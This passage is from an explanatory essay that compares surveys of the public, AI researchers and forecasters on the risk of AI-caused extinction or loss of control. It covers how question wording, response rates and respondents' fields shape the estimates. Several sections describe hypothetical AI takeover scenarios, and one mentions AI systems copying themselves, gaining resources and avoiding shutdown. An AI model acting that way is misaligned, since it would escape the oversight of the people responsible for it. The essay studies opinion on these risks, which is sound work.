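| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
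| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The 2026 results range from 27 to 73 percent. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. The Argument's poll also took place before the summer's incidents.

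YouGov's two questions come closest to separating extinction from loss of control. 63 percent of respondents thought AI was likely to escape human control and 53 percent thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 10 percent thought loss of control was likely but extinction was not.

It is also unclear how firmly people hold these beliefs. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI. They may have thought extinction was far away or that no politician could prevent it, or they may have given the question little thought.

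### Rogue machines, misuse and jobs

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's category of human misuse is also broad, covering both a government that spies on its citizens and a criminal who designs a virus.

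Even more people worry about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 put the figure at about 70 percent. Job losses are part of the theory of gradual disempowerment, but people who expect them may not expect workers to lose political influence too.

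Other questions ask what people want, which is easily confused with what they expect. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to keep AI under human control. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could give the same answer. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes it easier to agree, and the institute campaigns for such safeguards.

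### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Critics such as Timnit Gebru worry that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described present problems such as bias, or emphasised benefits.

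Participants who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about politics than about public opinion, because it measured people's opinions shortly after they had read a few headlines. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours. If it devotes a whole session to superintelligence, it cannot use that session for biased hiring software, even if its members care about both.

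### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024, it sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results were published in September 2026, but the answers predate all of that year's incidents.

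AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a few people gave very high estimates.

The median had doubled since 2023, from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean had risen only slightly from 16.2 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few of them change their answers. Across all versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 percent of researchers gave an answer of at least 10 percent, barely enough to make the median 10 percent.

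In the 2023 edition, the wording of the question affected the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different groups different versions of the question. The median estimate was 10 percent in the group asked only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI, but 5 percent for AI catastrophes of any kind. The first estimate should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland.

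Question wording affected the researchers' forecasts of AI progress even more. In the latest survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Since the wording moved their forecasts by 56 years, they probably don't have a precise estimate of extinction in mind either.

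The survey also asked how concerned researchers were about particular developments over the next thirty years.

| Development | Substantially or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

These answers fit the influence scenario, especially the version in which people direct the AI, better than the Skynet scenario. But people's concern about an outcome reflects both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be, and false information is already common. Also, a powerful AI with badly set goals would not have to use force.

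Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Most thought the main risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. But 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

### Who answers the question

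Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response. That result is compatible with the survey's extinction estimates, since a researcher can put extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about something happening now.

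Researchers who fear AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but they could compare researchers only by traits they could look up, not by the opinions of those who never replied. If everyone who ignored the latest invitation would have said 1 percent, the mean for all those invited would be less than 3 percent. Nobody has shown that the people who didn't reply differ this much from those who did, but a 10 percent response rate doesn't rule it out.

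Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. They answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked in 2023, but their median answer was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier survey. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved in the meantime, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

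Estimates of the risk also differ by field. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that Svenska Dagbladet recently asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put it at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

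### Specialists and trained forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent.

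The two groups remained far apart even though they had months to debate. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the issue for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. They disagreed much less about the chance of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become so dangerous.

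Superforecasters have better records than most people, but on questions that were settled within a few years. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that AI will advance slowly, though mathematical ability doesn't imply a desire for power. The institute found that participants who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

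### Personal estimates

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, agreed with him. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade". The newspaper's summary changes this to "this decade", which would end in less than five years.

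Hubinger is much more pessimistic than a typical researcher who gave AI Impacts an estimate of 10 percent. His estimate covers only extinction within ten years, whereas AI Impacts' general question has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but lose power. If a 10 percent risk recurred every decade for a century, the total risk would be about 65 percent.

Others have given similar or higher figures. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, calling 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews by Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind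 says at least 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Soares considers extinction the most likely outcome.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning is about losing control, so it would cover an outcome in which everyone survived.

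Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, dismisses such fears as science fiction, but a prediction can resemble fiction and still be true. Khlaaf's demand for claims that evidence could disprove is harder to answer. If one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2036 at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, they give survival a 90 percent and a 99.9 percent chance. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence for the second estimate, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare the two.

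Claims about what a superintelligent machine would do are easier to test when people say what they expect to see first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its worried and sceptical participants to identify possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down, but the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

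### Agreement without independent evidence

The people who make the many estimates near 10 percent know the same arguments and experiments, and often each other's figures, so their agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked AI Impacts' question, typically answered about 10 percent. It concludes that the models were probably repeating what they had learned from their training data, including published surveys of experts. Human experts can reason about the evidence for themselves, but another expert who says 10 percent also adds little unless they know something the others don't.

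### Which catastrophe people have in mind

AI Impacts' main question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10 percent could be giving extinction 9 percent or 1 percent, with the rest assigned to a slow loss of influence. People often lose this distinction when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". TVW also quotes LeCun, who considers an AI takeover unlikely but calls centralised control of AI "the biggest danger" because it would determine what information people receive. His answer to a question about extinction would not show that concern.

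In a 2021 survey that Astral Codex Ten discusses, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. The choices included a single superintelligence taking over, many AI systems gradually gaining influence, people pursuing the wrong measures of success, war, and deliberate misuse. The 75 people who replied spread their estimates fairly evenly and reported little confidence in them. They were not typical AI researchers, since they had chosen to work on these dangers, but even they had no clear favourite between a sudden seizure of power and a slow loss of control.
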